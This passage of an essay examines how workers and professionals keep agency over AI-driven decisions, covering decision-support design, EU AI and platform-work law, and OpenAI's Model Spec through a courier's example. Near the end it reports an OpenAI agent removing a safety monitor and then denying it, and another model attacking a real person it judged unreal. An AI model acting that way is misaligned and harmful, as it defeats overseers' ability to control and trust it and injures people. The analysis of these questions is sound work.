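To take a decision back from an AI assistant, a person needs an off switch, the skill to do the task, the information the assistant has collected, and enough time. Keeping that option open can also cost money. A hospital that lets software read its scans, for example, has to keep training people to read them even though it rarely needs them. Taking back control also doesn't undo the results of decisions the assistant has already made.

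Prunkl points out that the rule's requirements also depend on which people it refers to. An app may need a new setting if the rule refers to users, while a country may need a new law if it refers to citizens.

Rosa gains nothing if the choice belongs to her managers. If it belongs to each courier, she could turn off automatic assignment and pick from an open list of jobs, which would help her if the list included good ones. But the firm could offer every job first to couriers who had left automatic assignment on, leaving only the jobs they refused for the list. The couriers could prevent this by deciding together, perhaps by a vote, how the firm assigns work. A vote would protect them better against the firm, but couriers who were outvoted would have to accept the result.

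### Designing AI for people who make decisions

Buijsman and colleagues want doctors, judges, recruiters and others who use AI advice to make decisions to keep their skills and their own values. Experiments have found that the popular methods for explaining an AI's output do little to improve decisions, so the researchers suggest warning users when the output is likely to be wrong.

A program could warn a doctor that a patient is unlike those in its training data, or point to evidence it has not taken into account. NarxCare predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It examines the patient's history of buying medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a good reason to disregard the prediction. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. People quickly tire of permission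 requests, so designers would have to keep the warnings rare.

Their more promising proposal is to give people and AI separate tasks, instead of having people correct the AI's work. In one study they cite, consultants solved problems 23% less well when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. By contrast, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The radiologist and the AI examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found a possible cancer. This detected cancer better than two radiologists did and saved much of the work.

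Independent readings help because two readers may miss different things. If each finds 80% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will find 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. False alarms also add up. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, nearly 10% will have unnecessary tests. Real readers tend to miss some of the same difficult cases, so the gain will be smaller. But a radiologist who never sees the AI's answer cannot defer to it and keeps practising her own skill.

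When people and AI must share a task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, much as pilots have to keep up their training. They also suggest deliberate pauses, which they call "positive friction", so that users can notice whether the system is changing their values. And they want systems to adapt to users' values, especially those of people outside the Western cultures that most influence current models. Adapting this way could stop people from drifting towards the machine's values, but it requires a lot of personal information. A system that adapts too readily may also flatter its users.

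None of this helps someone who is afraid to use her own judgement. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may get a reputation as overprescribers and risk losing their licences. Buijsman and colleagues therefore think people should also redesign the rules and penalties around a system.

Their proposals concern the person making the decision, so in Rosa's firm they would mainly help her manager. The software could warn him that nearly all her refusals come at the end of the school day and that it has no data about her family. He could then give her back the Friday shift. But if he wants couriers who never refuse, the warning will only help him identify the ones with children.

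### Legal limits

Laws can protect people whose interests the deployer does not share. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but the Act's duties on human oversight do not yet apply.

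The ban on manipulation forbids some of the worst attacks on authenticity, even if a company did not intend the effect. But it is hard to prove that a particular person would have decided differently without the manipulation. In the experiment on sponsored books, the search-engine group's choices suggest that about 37% of those who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would have chosen one anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. The Act also refers to groups, so a regulator may be able to rely on an estimate like this, though a single shopper would find it much harder.

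The requirement of significant harm also excludes many cases. If Rosa's app secretly exploits her fear of falling behind to keep her working for another 15 minutes, she might have to show that exhaustion was endangering her. The ban doesn't cover the higher acceptance rate either, since the firm raised it without deceiving anyone.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with companies' use of algorithms to control workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that companies use algorithms to hire them, assign their work, set their pay and fire them. The directive gives workers new rights to get information about the automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions.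 Their representatives also gain rights to information and consultation (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

The directive also makes control a test of employment. According to *Zero for 27* (2026), from the blog Thoughts of European, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This fits Vacek's examples, in which people who have considerable control over others also take on responsibilities towards them.

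Most workers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that about half of the remaining countries were debating legislation and that late states risked fines. Unions fear that some governments will weaken their existing labour laws. Until a country writes the directive into its law, a courier there generally cannot rely on it against a private company.

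Even a country that adopts the directive may leave gaps. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. A subcontractor may be a courier's legal employer, and owe her an employer's duties, while the platform's software directs her work. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that this would help. The directive also covers only platform work, so a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software needs other laws to protect her.

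If Rosa's country adopted the directive, she could find out how the system uses her refusals and ask a person to review the loss of her shift. This would help her if the system had counted a refusal she never made. If it had applied the 90% rule correctly, the reviewer might just confirm the result. Changing the rule itself would take bargaining, and there the consultation rights may help her more than the review.

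### Whose instructions a model follows

AI companies set limits of their own through the rules they train models to follow. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries in the Spec. Developers who build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the developers' limits. Rosa's firm would count as a developer if it built its scheduling system on an OpenAI model.

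Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that promoting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that he might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This is a sensible compromise between following every instruction and taking over, and it would address some of the cases in which users let Claude decide for them.

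According to Mowshowitz, the rules also require models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and forbid them from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. A model must also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it seems to be in a simulation. A rule like this might have helped with Mythos 5, another company's model, which attacked a real person after concluding that he was not real. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all of an action's effects. This is a good point, since harm to the target may be a direct effect.

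Written rules do not guarantee good behaviour, however. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company disclosed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The Spec also does not bind other companies' models, or models that anyone can download and retrain.

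Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on supporting human agency as defaults too, so naming agency as a value does not guarantee that every user benefits. This flexibility is useful for someone practising for a debate, who may want a chatbot that argues one side and never helps him reflect. But it also lets a deployer decide how much help its workers get.

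Suppose Rosa's app includes a chatbot built on one of these models, and she asks it how to refuse more jobs without losing her Friday shift. If the firm has told it to discuss only the jobs on offer, the chatbot might decline to help, and she would have to ask a different assistant or her union.

Rosa is not a user when the model only schedules her work. The value of care is supposed to include attention to the circumstances of people affected, so the model might tell the manager that a 90% rate would be hard on parents. If he went ahead anyway, respect for his agency would normally be a reason to do what he asked. Mowshowitz reports that the rules developers and users cannot override now put more emphasis on violations of the law. If Rosa's country had adopted the Platform Work Directive, the model might therefore refuse to help the firm deny her a human review, but it would probably still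 enforce the 90% rate.
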